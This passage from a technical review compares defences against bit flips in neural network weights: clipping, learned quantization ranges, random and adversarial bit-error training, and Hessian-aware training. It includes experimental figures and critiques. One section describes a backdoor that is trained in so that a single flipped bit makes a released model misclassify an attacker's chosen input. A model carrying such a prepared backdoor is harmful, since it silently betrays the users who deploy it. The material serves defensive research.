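| 0.05 | 7.18% | 7.30% |

Label smoothing removed most or all of the gain from clipping at the two looser limits but made almost no difference at a limit of 0.05. This may be because, under such a tight limit, many weights must contribute to produce even a probability of 0.9.

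The experiment supports the explanation but does not prove it, because label smoothing also narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the others. An error can more easily change the prediction when this gap is small, regardless of how many weights produce it.

Other ways of restraining the weights were much less effective. The best setting of weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero, raised the test error at a 1% bit error rate from 32.05% to 37.58%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered it only to 26.92%.

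### Chosen flips

Spreading the work over more weights should also help against an attacker, who would have to flip more of them. Stutz and colleagues tested this with progressive bit search and with their own attack. Their attack changes many weights at once along the gradient of the loss. It then keeps only the largest changes that fit the flip budget, with at most one flipped bit per weight, and repeats. They ran it 80 times with different settings, including runs that pushed all images towards one class and runs that attacked only the first or last layer, and reported the worst result. These are the test errors for SimpleNet on CIFAR-10, with a clipping limit of 0.05:

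| Flips allowed | Progressive bit search, unclipped | Progressive bit search, clipped | Their attack, unclipped | Their attack, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 34.42% | 14.84% | 91.18% | 20.48% |
| 320 | 89.01% | 24.96% | 91.18% | 60.76% |
| 640 | 90.10% | 49.56% | 91.18% | 83.93% |
| 960 | 90.02% | 51.88% | not tested | not tested |

Under progressive bit search, the unclipped network was close to chance level after 320 flips, while the clipped one still classified almost half the images correctly after 960. Clipping therefore at least tripled the number of flips needed to break the network. The stronger attack broke the unclipped network with 160 flips or fewer, but the clipped one was still slightly above chance level after 640, so clipping raised the number needed more than fourfold. Clipping reduced clean accuracy by about half a percentage point, far less than binarization did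 in the experiments by He and colleagues.

The clipped network was still vulnerable to attacks on its first layer. With 320 flips, an attack there raised its test error to 60.76%, while the worst attack on the last layer raised it to 35.86%. A defender who tested only the last layer would have greatly overestimated the protection.

The gain from clipping also varied between tasks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 80 flips raised the test error to 85.09% with clipping and 91.08% without it, so clipping provided almost no protection. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, 80 flips raised the error to 54.47% with clipping and 99.70% without it, but 240 flips raised the clipped network's error to 96.37%.

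A more serious limitation is that the clipped network's robustness depends on the type of normalization. SimpleNet used group normalization, which calculates the average and spread separately for each image. Many image classifiers, including the ones that Rakin and colleagues attacked, use batch normalization, which at test time relies on averages stored during training. When Stutz and colleagues trained the clipped network with batch normalization, progressive bit search raised its error to 89.48% with only 160 flips, compared with 14.84% under group normalization.

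Random errors showed a similar pattern. At a 0.5% bit error rate, the unclipped network's test error was 11.28% with group normalization and 52.52% with batch normalization. The batch-normalized network's error fell to 9.63% when it calculated its averages from the test images instead of using the stored ones. The stored averages apparently no longer fit the network once flips have changed its weights. Adding clipping to an ordinary batch-normalized classifier will therefore probably not produce the gains in the table.

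### Learning the range during training

With clipping, the engineer has to find a good limit by trial and error. *Training DNNs Resilient to Adversarial and Random Bit-Flips by Learning Quantization Ranges* (Chitsaz, Mordido and colleagues, 2023) presents weight clipping-aware training (WCAT), which instead learns a limit for each layer during training. Chitsaz's master's thesis, *Robust Quantization for Enhanced Energy Efficiency and Bit Error Tolerance in DNNs* (Chitsaz Zade Allaf, 2023), gives the details.

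A wide range makes each bit flip more damaging, but a narrow one cuts off large weights that the network needs. The thesis first illustrates this trade-off with a small digit classifier, for which the range with the lowest loss became narrower as the bit error rate rose.

WCAT gives each layer l a learned range αₗ. As in binarization-aware training, the computer updates a floating-point copy w of each weight, but here the network uses a clipped and quantized version:

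ŵ = s · round(clip(w, −α, α) / s), where s = α / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

and b is the number of bits. With 8 bits, s is α/127. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on wide ranges:

L(ŵ) + (λ/2) · Σₗ αₗ²

α affects the loss only through the weights outside the range. The network replaces any weight above α with α and any weight below −α with −α, so raising α by 0.01 raises the first value by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01. WCAT therefore sets the gradient of ŵ with respect to α to 1 above the range, −1 below it and 0 inside it. Multiplying each of these by the loss gradient for that weight and adding the results gives the gradient of the loss with respect to α.

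In a large layer this sum can be so big that training becomes unstable, so WCAT divides it by the square root of the number of weights in the layer. For example, in a layer with 10,000 weights and an α of 0.2, one weight might have a floating-point copy of 0.3 and a loss gradient of −0.05. Increasing α would reduce the loss, and after division by 100 this weight contributes 0.0005 towards an increase. With a λ of 0.01, the penalty contributes 0.002 towards a decrease, so the range would shrink if this were the only clipped weight but grow if there were five like it.

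WCAT also keeps updating the floating-point copies of clipped weights. In some earlier methods their gradient was zero, so these weights stayed frozen and their values could improve only if the range widened. WCAT applies the straight-through estimator to the clipping too, so a clipped weight can move back into the range without α increasing.

Chitsaz Zade Allaf tested different values of λ on 4-bit networks and recorded their accuracy under random errors:

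| Network | λ | Accuracy, no bit errors | Accuracy, 0.1% bit error rate | Accuracy, 1% bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 92.48% | 91.55% | 77.72% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 92.41% | 91.93% | 83.42% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 91.88% | 91.69% | 88.62% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.001 | 70.07% | 63.26% | 9.1% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.01 | 69.28% | 66.96% | 36.83% |
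| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.5 | 66.56% | 65.11% | 47.26% |

On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty raised accuracy by almost 11 points at a 1% bit error rate and lowered it by only 0.6 points without errors. On ImageNet, a penalty with a λ of 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points, and the network still lost about 19 points at a 1% bit error rate.

The objection to simple clipping also applies here. A network could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its weights together, which would not make it more robust. However, results at a 1% bit error rate improved steadily as λ grew, which suggests that uniform shrinking was not the main effect.

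Dividing the gradient of α was essential when the penalty was weak. Without it, the ResNet-20 with a λ of 0.001 had an accuracy of 23.02% at a 1% bit error rate, instead of 83.42%. Setting the starting value of α from the average and spread of the layer's weights, rather than from the largest weight, raised the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 42.23% to 52.49% at a 0.05% bit error rate.

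WCAT still needs tuning, since the engineer has to choose λ. Per-layer clipping was difficult to tune in the same experiments, and its best limit was 0.3, 0.4 or 0.7 depending on the network and task.

To test robustness to flips chosen by an attacker, Chitsaz Zade Allaf counted how many flips a progressive bit search needed to bring accuracy close to chance, averaging over ten runs. The comparison covered ordinary quantization, per-layer clipping and LSQ, which learns the quantization step for accuracy alone. Chitsaz and colleagues report that WCAT made networks significantly more robust to these attacks. A 2026 re-test compared WCAT with other defences under one attack, and LEAN, a later defence by Rahaman and Bhunia, includes its own term for limiting the range of the weights.

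### Training against altered images can widen the range

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it. But in *Mind the Scaling Factors* (presented at the chip-design conference DATE in 2022), Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues found that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to hardware faults than ordinary ones.

They traced the difference to the scaling factors, which determine how far a bit flip moves a weight. If adversarial training doubled a layer's scaling factor while most of its weights stayed the same size, each flip would move a weight twice as far relative to the other weights in the layer. A classifier that resists altered images therefore needs a separate test with flipped bits.

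## Training on deliberately injected bit errors

Flipping bits during training teaches a network to work while some of its weights are wrong. This is a more direct approach than weight clipping, which improves robustness without injecting any errors. Stutz and colleagues developed two versions. Random bit error training (RandBET) flips bits at random, and adversarial bit error training (AdvBET) flips bits that an attack has picked. Their main experiments combine each method with weight clipping.

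### Random bit error training

Each step of RandBET runs the same batch of images through the network twice:

1. The computer clips the floating-point weights and quantizes them to integers.
2. It converts the integers back to real values, runs the batch and computes the gradient of the loss.
3. It copies the integers and flips each bit of the copy with probability p.
4. It converts the damaged copy back to real values, runs the batch again and computes a second gradient.
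5. It adds the two gradients and uses the sum to update the floating-point weights, which still contain no errors.

Training therefore minimizes the average of

L(w) + L(w̃), where w̃ = Q⁻¹(flipₚ(Q(w))).

Here Q turns the weights into integers, flipₚ flips each bit with probability p, and Q⁻¹ turns the integers back into real values. The first term protects clean accuracy and keeps training stable.

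Neither rounding nor flipping has a usable gradient, so the computer again uses the straight-through estimator and applies the gradient for the damaged value to the undamaged weight. For example, in a layer whose largest weight is 0.1, a sign-bit flip turns a weight of 0.02 into about −0.08. If this weight's gradient is −0.1 in the clean network and 0.3 in the damaged one, the two sum to 0.2, and a learning rate of 0.05 lowers the floating-point weight from 0.02 to 0.01. The computer then discards the damaged copy and draws new flips for the next step. The other weights also receive gradients from the damaged network, so training adjusts them to compensate for the flipped one.

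Flipping bits from the start of training can prevent the network from learning at all, so on CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues wait until the clean loss is below 1.75 before flipping any. A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.30. The second pass should roughly double the training time, and in their unoptimized code it tripled, but the trained network runs at its normal speed.

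These are the test errors for the 8-bit SimpleNet on CIFAR-10, with a p of 1% in all the RandBET runs:

| Training | No bit errors | 1% bit error rate | 1.5% bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no injected errors | 4.32% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| RandBET, very loose limit of 1 | 7.38% | 14.90% | 21.08% |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 4.82% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| RandBET, clipping at 0.1 | 4.90% | 7.41% | 8.65% |
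| Per-layer clipping at 0.25 | 4.96% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| RandBET, per-layer clipping at 0.25 | 4.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

With almost no clipping, RandBET halved the error at a 1% bit error rate, but clipping at 0.1 worked better and reduced clean accuracy less. Stutz and colleagues found that RandBET alone makes the largest weights larger, which widens the quantization range. Neither letting only the clean gradients widen the range nor raising p gradually helped.

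Injecting bit errors while training networks with clipped weights lowered test error slightly further than clipping alone. The gain was much larger for ResNet-50, where clipping alone left a test error of 36.39% at a 1.5% bit error rate and RandBET reduced it to 11.27%.

If a designer does not yet know which number format the network will run in, training can replace randomly chosen weights with random values instead of flipping bits. With per-layer clipping at 0.2, this gave a test error of 6.58% at a 1% bit error rate, compared with 6.29% for training with real bit flips and 6.85% for clipping alone.

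Training on bit errors in the weights gives little protection against errors elsewhere. An accelerator may store input images and intermediate results in the same unreliable memory as the weights. When 0.5% of the bits in the input images flipped, a network trained with RandBET had a test error of 22.4%. Flipping input bits during training as well lowered this to 9.1%. But training with bit flips in weights, inputs and intermediate results together raised the test error measured without flips from 4.62% to 9.16%.

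### Updates that take the flip into account

Applying the gradient directly works well for INT8 weights because flipping a high bit adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so a small increase in the undamaged weight usually increases the damaged one equally. In a binarized network, a flip reverses the weight's sign, so increasing the undamaged weight decreases the damaged one. The training method must either account for this reversal or ignore it.

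Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks*, set out both options. Let M be −1 for a flipped weight and +1 for any other, and let g be the loss gradient for the value the damaged network actually used. The two gradients for the stored weight are:

- **Flip-aware:** M · g
- **Flip-unaware:** g

If a stored +1 has flipped to −1 and raising the value in use would reduce the loss, the flip-unaware update raises the stored weight, while the flip-aware update lowers it because a stored −1 would have flipped to +1. Lowering the stored weight is useful if the same bit flips again, but harmful if it does not.

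Hirtzlin and colleagues studied resistive memory, a low-power type of memory that gets about 3.3% of bits wrong in its lowest-power setting. They trained binarized networks with random bit flips, but their fully connected networks became less accurate when fewer bits were wrong than in training. Responding to this work, Buschjäger and colleagues attribute the drop to flip-aware updates and recommend flip-unaware updates, which RandBET also uses.

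They trained networks with flip probabilities from 1% to 20% and saw no such overfitting to one error rate. However, networks that did better at high error rates could do worse at low ones. They did not compare the two updates directly, so their preference for the flip-unaware update is plausible but untested.

Buschjäger and colleagues also tried to make binarized networks robust without injecting errors. Each neuron in such a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, all of which are +1 or −1, adds the products, and outputs the sign of the sum. One flipped weight changes the sum by 2, so a sum of 9 stays positive until five weights flip. The researchers added a penalty for sums close to the point where the output changes sign. The sums moved away from that point, but the network did not become more robust, and its accuracy fell at every bit error rate, including zero.

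### Training on one chip's errors

The memory cells that fail at low voltage are the ones that manufacturing left weak by chance, so each memory array has its own nearly fixed error pattern. Lowering the voltage further adds new errors to the existing ones. In some earlier designs, engineers measured which cells failed on a particular chip and trained the network on exactly those errors. They had to repeat the measurement for every chip, memory array and voltage, which Stutz and colleagues describe as expensive.

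A more basic problem with such training is that the network can become less accurate when the chip's voltage is raised, even though a higher voltage causes fewer bit errors. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern with a 2.5% bit error rate, and its test error on that pattern was 7.87%. They then simulated a higher voltage by keeping only some of those errors, so that 1% of the bits were wrong, and the test error rose to 14.14%. On a real chip, raising the voltage reduced the bit error rate from 0.63% to 0.1% but increased the test error from 10.76% to 85.84%.

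The likely reason is that when a bit is always wrong, training adjusts the weight so that its value is useful with the error included. When the cell starts working again, the weight changes by as much as it would if that bit flipped, so the repaired bit acts as an error in this network.

A new pattern of bit errors reduces accuracy even more. With clipping at 0.15, a network trained on a fixed pattern at a 2.5% bit error rate had a test error of 7.41% on that pattern and 61.59% on random patterns at the same rate.

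RandBET draws a new pattern at every step, so the network cannot count on any particular bit being wrong. To see whether this robustness carries over, Stutz and colleagues tested it on error patterns measured on three real chips. These are the test errors with per-layer clipping at 0.15 and, for RandBET, a p of 2%:

| Chip | Bit error rate | No clipping | Clipping only | Clipping and RandBET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
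| 1 | 2.75% | 89.84% | 8.48% | 7.58% |
| 2 | 1.08% | 74.00% | 8.97% | 7.34% |
| 3 | about 0.5% | 80.49% | 16.14% | 8.63% |

RandBET still worked on chip 2, where the errors lie mostly along columns and usually turn a 0 into a 1, unlike the even, independent errors used in training. On the first two chips, however, clipping accounted for most of the improvement, and RandBET lowered the error by only one or two points. It helped most on chip 3, where it nearly halved the error, but that gain depended on per-layer clipping. With a single limit of 0.05 for the whole network, RandBET raised the error there from 11.88% to 12.44%.

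For the network in the last column, the average error at a 1% bit error rate was the same, 6.12%, over 50 random patterns and over a million. Stutz and colleagues use the larger test to show that, with 99% probability, the true average error is at most 4.1 percentage points higher than the measured one. This bound applies only to random patterns, not to flips chosen by an attacker.

### Adversarial bit error training

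AdvBET trains the network against chosen flips. It looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst set of flips within a budget of ε:

minimize over w: the average of max L(Q⁻¹(ṽ)),

where the maximum covers all damaged integer weights ṽ that differ from Q(w) in at most ε bits overall and at most one bit per weight. The computer cannot try every set, so at each training step it runs a short version of the gradient attack that Stutz and colleagues also use for testing:

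1. It flips a random number of bits, between 0 and ε. The loss of a trained network is close to zero, so a search that began from the clean weights would have little to go on.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss and moves a floating-point copy of each weight in the direction that increases the loss. The computer rescales the gradient in each layer so that its largest entry is 1.
3. It quantizes the result, keeps the ε weights that have moved furthest from their original values, and resets the others.
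4. In each weight it keeps, it retains only the highest bit that changed. If the integer 5 has moved to 20, for instance, bits b₄ and b₀ have changed. Keeping only b₄ gives 21.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, for ten rounds in all. The attack used for testing runs for 100.

The outer update then applies the gradient computed at the attacked weights to the undamaged floating-point weights, as in RandBET. Unlike RandBET, AdvBET omits the loss on the clean weights. It also clips each gradient entry to between −0.05 and 0.05, because the loss after an attack can be ten to a hundred times the clean loss.

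Progressive bit search would be too slow for this purpose. In these experiments, each round took one to two seconds and made five flips, so finding 160 flips would take at least half a minute per training step. Each round of the gradient attack took 0.15 to 0.2 seconds regardless of the number of flips, so all ten rounds took about two seconds.

Stutz and colleagues trained AdvBET with a budget of 160 flips and tested it against the worst of 80 attack runs. All the defended networks below use a clipping limit of 0.05, and RandBET uses a p of 2%. These are the test errors on CIFAR-10:

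| Training | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| Clipping only | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| RandBET | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| AdvBET | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

With up to 320 adversarially chosen bit flips, AdvBET kept the test error at 26.22%, while the ordinary network was no better than chance. Clipping and training on random errors achieved most of that improvement without adversarial training, reducing the error to 33.86%. At 160 and 480 flips, RandBET was marginally better than AdvBET.

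Training on random bit errors protects surprisingly well against bit errors chosen by an attacker. Classifiers trained on images with random noise, by contrast, usually remain vulnerable to images altered by an attacker. Stutz and colleagues suggest that RandBET helps because it injects so many errors. At a p of 2%, it flips about 880,000 bits at every step, of which 110,000 are top bits. If those top-bit flips are spread evenly across the weights, about 1,100 of them hit the most sensitive 1%, which is more than the largest attack budget in the table. The network therefore often trains with many of its most sensitive weights damaged, although rarely in the worst combination.

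AdvBET's clearest advantage over clipping alone was in the first layer, where it cut the test error under 320 flips from 60.76% to 12.33%. The last layer was then the most vulnerable, and attacking it produced the 26.22% test error in the table.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On MNIST, adversarial training was by far the best method. Under 240 flips, the test error was 90.11% with clipping, 81.16% with RandBET and 31.23% with a version of AdvBET that trains against attacks aimed at one class. On TinyImageNet, AdvBET lowered the error under 160 flips from 82.94% to 61.06%, but under 240 flips all the networks were close to chance.

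AdvBET is also hard to tune. On CIFAR-10, raising the training budget from 160 to 320 flips increased the test error under 320 flips from 26.22% to 42.79%. On MNIST, raising the budget from 160 to 240 flips increased the error under 160 flips from 21.08% to 82.83%. Adding momentum to the attack used in training, so that each move continued partly in the direction of the last one, brought the error down to 21.66%.

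### The disagreement over adversarial training

He et al. (2020) judged training on injected bit errors unpromising because it made their ResNet-20 easier to break and seemed unable to cover every damaging combination of bit flips. Stutz et al. report that it made networks harder to break, but their experiment differed from He et al.'s in almost every respect.

He and colleagues used progressive bit search to choose the training flips, while Stutz and colleagues used their gradient attack, with up to 160 flips at each step. SimpleNet has about twenty times as many weights as ResNet-20 and used group normalization instead of batch normalization, which is common in ResNets but less robust. Stutz and colleagues also clipped the weights, a defence they proposed only after He and colleagues had run their experiment.

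These differences matter more than the adversarial flips do. Stutz and colleagues also counted how many flips progressive bit search needed to raise the test error on CIFAR-10 to 90%:

| Training of SimpleNet | Batch normalization | Group normalization |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 54 | 385 |
| Clipping at 0.05 | 213 | 1,725 |
| RandBET, clipping at 0.05 | not tested | 2,253 |
| AdvBET, clipping at 0.05 | not tested | 2,187 |

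Changing the normalization raised the undefended network's flip count about sevenfold, and clipping raised it by another factor of 4.5. AdvBET raised the count only 27% above that for clipping, and training on random errors did at least as well. The protection is weaker than even the highest count suggests, since the gradient attack raised the RandBET network's test error to 80.36% with 640 flips.

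The two verdicts therefore conflict less than they seem to. Stutz and colleagues show that adversarial training can make a clipped network more robust, most clearly on MNIST, but not that it works without clipping, which is closer to what He and colleagues tested. The doubt about covering every combination has some support, because larger training budgets stopped helping on CIFAR-10. But a network trained on at most 160 flips resisted 320, so it learned more than a fixed list of bad combinations. The failures on MNIST show that poor settings can ruin the method, so one unsuccessful attempt is weak evidence against it.

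In a fair test, researchers would train ResNet-20 and SimpleNet, each with and without clipping, under the same type of normalization. They would train each version several times under each of four conditions: no flips, random flips, flips from progressive bit search, and flips from the gradient attack. They would then attack every trained network with both progressive bit search and the gradient attack, including attacks aimed at a single class.

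If the gradient attack's flips made an unclipped ResNet-20 more robust while those from progressive bit search did not, the choice of attack would explain the failure in 2020. If adversarial flips helped only clipped networks, training on them would require clipping to work. If random flips did equally well in both clipped and unclipped networks, the compute-intensive search for damaging flips would not be worth running.

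### Training a network to fail after one flip

The person who trains a network can also make it more vulnerable. Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, describe an attacker who prepares a model and gives it to the victim. The attacker might be an employee responsible for training, or someone who uploads models to a public site. The released model performs normally and classifies the attacker's chosen input correctly. Once the model is running on the victim's machine, the attacker flips a bit, and the model then misclassifies that input but still works normally on others.

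The attacker trains two versions of the model together, one harmless and one malicious, and keeps their stored bits as similar as possible. On standard image datasets, Dong and colleagues needed only about one flip on average to turn the harmless version into the malicious one. Bai and colleagues' attack, which has the same goal but targets ordinarily trained networks, needed between five and nine flips on undefended models. Needing fewer flips makes an attack more practical because Rowhammer can often flip one bit in a given region of memory, but flipping several close together is much harder.

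A flip count measured on an honestly trained network is therefore weak evidence of how robust a downloaded copy is, even if the copy has the same architecture and accuracy. Checking the copy's accuracy would not reveal a prepared flip. Progressive bit search could easily miss it, because the search looks for flips that raise the overall loss, and the prepared flip changes the answer for only one input. Someone who needs protection against bit flips has to know who trained the model and whether anyone could have altered it since.

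## Flattening the loss surface

Hessian-aware training aims to make the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights. Pranto and colleagues proposed it in 2025, and the final version appeared as *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, weight clipping limits how far a bit flip can move a weight, and training on injected errors prepares a network to work with damaged weights.

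The tests mainly used networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. The method lowered the share of weights with a damaging bit by 6 to 12 percentage points, and progressive bit search needed two to three times as many flips. About a third of the weights still had a bit that could do serious harm if flipped alone.

### Why low curvature should help

When one weight changes by Δ and the others stay the same, the loss changes by roughly

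gΔ + ½hΔ²

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, and h is the second derivative, or curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. Late in training most gradients are close to zero, so the curvature term can account for much of the increase in the loss. With a gradient of zero, a curvature of 0.1 and the sign-bit step of 0.504 from the earlier INT8 example, the estimated increase is about 0.013, and halving the curvature would halve it.

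The Hessian is the table of second derivatives for every pair of weights. Its diagonal holds each weight's own curvature, and the Hessian trace is the sum of that diagonal. To see why the trace matters, suppose that every weight receives an independent random error with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The gradient terms and the terms for pairs of weights average out to zero, which leaves an average loss increase of about

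(σ²/2) · Tr(H).

By this estimate, a 30% lower trace means 30% less average damage from small random errors. The argument is weaker against an attacker, who picks the most damaging weights. The trace sums curvature over millions of weights, so it can fall substantially even if the curvature of the sharpest few doesn't change.

### Estimating the trace and training on it

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has about 120 trillion entries, far too many to compute at every training step. Hutchinson's method estimates the trace without them. The computer draws p random vectors v, in which every entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and averages:

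Tr(H) ≈ (1/p) · Σᵢ vᵢᵀHvᵢ.

A network with two weights might have curvatures of 3 and 2 and a mixed second derivative of 1. The vector (1, 1) then gives 3 + 2 + 2·1 = 7, and the vector (1, −1) gives 3 + 2 − 2·1 = 3. Their average is 5, the trace. The mixed term cancels because its sign depends on the vector's random signs, while each weight's own curvature is always added.

To get Hv, the computer calculates the gradient, multiplies it by v and differentiates the result. It never has to build the Hessian. Each training step then goes as follows:

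1. The computer draws a batch of images and calculates the ordinary loss L.
2. It draws the random vectors, estimates the trace and records the curvature along each vector.
3. It compares the median of these curvatures with a threshold τ from earlier in training, which starts at zero.
4. If the median is above τ, it minimizes L + α · Tr(H). Otherwise it minimizes L alone.
5. It updates the weights, and it updates τ as training goes on.

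The rule in step 4 keeps training stable by applying the penalty only when curvature is higher than before. Pranto and colleagues describe the threshold inconsistently. They use the median from an earlier batch in the pseudocode, but in the text they mention both the average of earlier traces and a value from the previous epoch (one pass through the training data). The penalty strength α was 1 for MNIST, 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for ImageNet.

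They also say the penalty uses only the 50 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which are the curvatures in the sharpest directions. On MNIST this gave an average trace of 86.94, compared with 128.58 for standard training and 126.15 with 10 eigenvalues. However, the formula they print for an eigenvalue measures curvature along a random vector, which is rarely one of the sharpest directions, so it is unclear how well the penalty targets them.

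Differentiating the curvature penalty is slow. It increased the time per epoch for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 36 seconds to 342. For ImageNet, Pranto and colleagues started from trained networks and fine-tuned all the weights, but calculated the penalty only for the last layer. For ResNet-50, this took about 1.18 times as long as normal training, and covering the last four layers would have taken 2.3 times as long.

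### Results for single flips

In their main test, Pranto and colleagues, like Hong and colleagues, flip one bit at a time and count erratic parameters, which are weights where flipping a single bit can lower accuracy by more than 10%. They tried all 32 bits of every weight in two small MNIST classifiers, BaseNet and LeNet. Doing the same for ResNet-18 would have taken 503 days, so they tried only the exponent bits in that network. On ImageNet they tried only the top exponent bit, and for ResNet-50 they sampled half of the weights in the convolutional layers.

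| Network and task | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, Hessian-aware | Erratic, standard | Erratic, Hessian-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseNet, MNIST | 98.73% | 98.66% | 48.27% | 38.83% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.61% | 98.91% | 46.57% | 34.59% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.43% | 93.68% | 40.12% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.13% | 75.09% | 43.35% | 36.59% |
| DeiT-Tiny, ImageNet | 72.19% | 71.93% | 43.67% | 36.84% |

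DeiT-Tiny is a small image classifier that uses the transformer design, as language models do. Its result is close to those of the two ResNets, so the effect is not limited to convolutional networks.

The two percentages for ResNet-50 do not match the underlying counts. Among 13.79 million tested weights, Pranto and colleagues found about 5.28 million erratic parameters before and 4.46 million after, or 38.3% and 32.3%. The reduction is still about 6 percentage points.

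Pranto and colleagues also report that the number of bits whose flip causes a 90% to 100% drop in accuracy fell by 20% to 50%. This count matters more to a defender than the number of erratic parameters, because a network that loses 95% of its accuracy is useless, while one that loses 11% may still work.

It is less certain that flatness caused these gains. The standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while the Hessian-aware ones used RMSProp, which adapts the update size for each weight. On ImageNet, the standard ResNet-50 was a downloaded model, while the Hessian-aware one received extra fine-tuning with RMSProp. A fairer baseline would have received the same fine-tuning without the penalty.

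Some evidence suggests that the penalty itself flattened the loss. On CIFAR-10, the average trace was 3,809 with standard training, 3,543 with a very weak penalty and 2,730 with the chosen penalty. But Pranto and colleagues did not count erratic parameters for the weak penalty, so the experiment does not link the lower trace to the lower count.

The ResNet-50 result is another reason to doubt that flattening the last layer was the main cause of the improvement. If it were, the last layer should have improved the most, because the penalty covered only that layer. Instead, the share of erratic parameters fell by 5.4 points there and by 6.0 points in the convolutional layers. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where the penalty covered the whole network, the last layer did improve far more than the others, with its share falling from 44.86% to 25.80%. This hardly affected the total because the layer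 holds only 5,120 weights.

### Results for several flips

Pranto and colleagues also ran progressive bit search on two ImageNet classifiers until accuracy fell to 0.1%. The number of flips required rose from 13 to 31 for ResNet-18 (2.4-fold) and from 11 to 29 for ResNet-50 (2.6-fold).

The baseline counts of 13 and 11 equal the medians that Rakin, He and Fan published in 2019 for INT8 versions of the same networks. This suggests that the test used quantized weights, unlike the single-flip test, and that the baselines may come from the earlier paper. Flip counts can vary severalfold between runs, and Pranto and colleagues don't report the spread, so a single count of 31 is weak evidence of a 2.4-fold gain. Similar gains on two networks do make chance a less likely explanation, though.

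These tests also covered only attacks on overall accuracy. A test against T-BFA, a targeted attack, would have been informative because T-BFA concentrates its flips in the last layer, so a flatter last layer might help most against it.

### An exponent flip is not a small change

The argument for low curvature relies on an approximation that holds near the trained weights. A sign-bit flip in INT8 already moves a weight far enough to make the approximation less reliable, and a flip in the top exponent bit moves it far beyond the range where the approximation holds. In the earlier example, where a weight jumps from 0.002 to 6.8 × 10³⁵, a curvature of one millionth gives a predicted loss increase of about 2 × 10⁶⁵. Making the curvature a thousand times smaller lowers the prediction to 2 × 10⁶², which is equally meaningless.

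These flips also matter most in floating-point networks. The top exponent bit accounted for about 93% of the damaging flips in BaseNet and 91% in LeNet. Pranto and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had linked a low trace only to resistance against small, bounded changes, and that it was unclear whether the benefit would extend to bit flips. Their tests show fewer damaging flips, but the argument from small changes cannot explain why.

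A drop in the number of damaging bit flips may have little to do with curvature. Flipping an exponent bit keeps the weight's sign, so a negative weight can become hugely negative, which Hong and colleagues found often does little damage. A huge weight also does no harm if its input is zero. A training method that produced more negative weights or more zero inputs would therefore reduce the number of damaging flips even if it didn't flatten the loss surface. Comparing the signs of the weights and the share of zero inputs before and after training would test this explanation.

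Hessian-aware training helped more clearly when the changes to the weights were small. When Pranto and colleagues rounded the weights of their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to 4 bits, accuracy was 90.26% with the method and 88.01% without it. With 4 bits in the convolutional layers and 2 in the fully connected layer, accuracy was 78.69% with the method and 68.19% without it. LeNet did slightly worse with the method at 4 bits, but the ResNet-18 results are what the theory predicts, because rounding changes every weight by a small amount, whereas an attack changes a few weights by a large amount.

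### What changes for a one-flip attacker

Hessian-aware training reduced the number of erratic parameters in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 4.4 million to about 3.7 million. But an attacker who knows the weights and can flip any bit needs only one of them, so the method provides almost no protection against that attacker.

Flattening the loss surface can help when the attacker has little choice over which bits to flip. Rowhammer can flip only weak memory cells, and a model with fewer damaging bits is less likely to have one stored in such a cell. As a rough estimate, suppose that each erratic parameter has exactly one damaging bit among its 32. A random flip then has a 1.25% chance of hitting a damaging bit in the standard ResNet-18 and a 1.05% chance in the Hessian-aware one. For an even chance of at least one hit, an attacker would need about 55 random flips in the standard model and 66 in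 the Hessian-aware one.

The gain is larger if the attacker wants a near-total collapse. In the best case in these experiments, half as many bits could cause such a collapse, so the attacker would need roughly twice as many random flips. A detection scheme would also have fewer weights to guard, and Pranto and colleagues report that such schemes worked better or had lower overhead on their networks.

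Changing the number format protects against a single flip much better than flattening the loss surface does. Quantizing or binarizing the digit classifiers of Hong and colleagues left almost no erratic parameters. An engineer worried about single flips should start by replacing floating-point weights, although the few values that quantized models keep in wide formats remain exposed.

### A lower trace can be an illusion

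The Hessian trace also depends on the scale of the weights, even when that scale doesn't affect the network's predictions. Doubling all the weights in a layer leaves every prediction the same if a normalization layer cancels the change. But the weights must then move twice as far to change the loss by the same amount, so the second derivatives with respect to them fall to a quarter.

Doubling the weights doubles the INT8 flip step Δ, so Δ² quadruples. The curvature h falls to a quarter, which leaves the curvature term ½hΔ² the same. Training could lower the trace in this way without making any flip less harmful, just as shrinking all the weights together narrows their range without making the network more robust.

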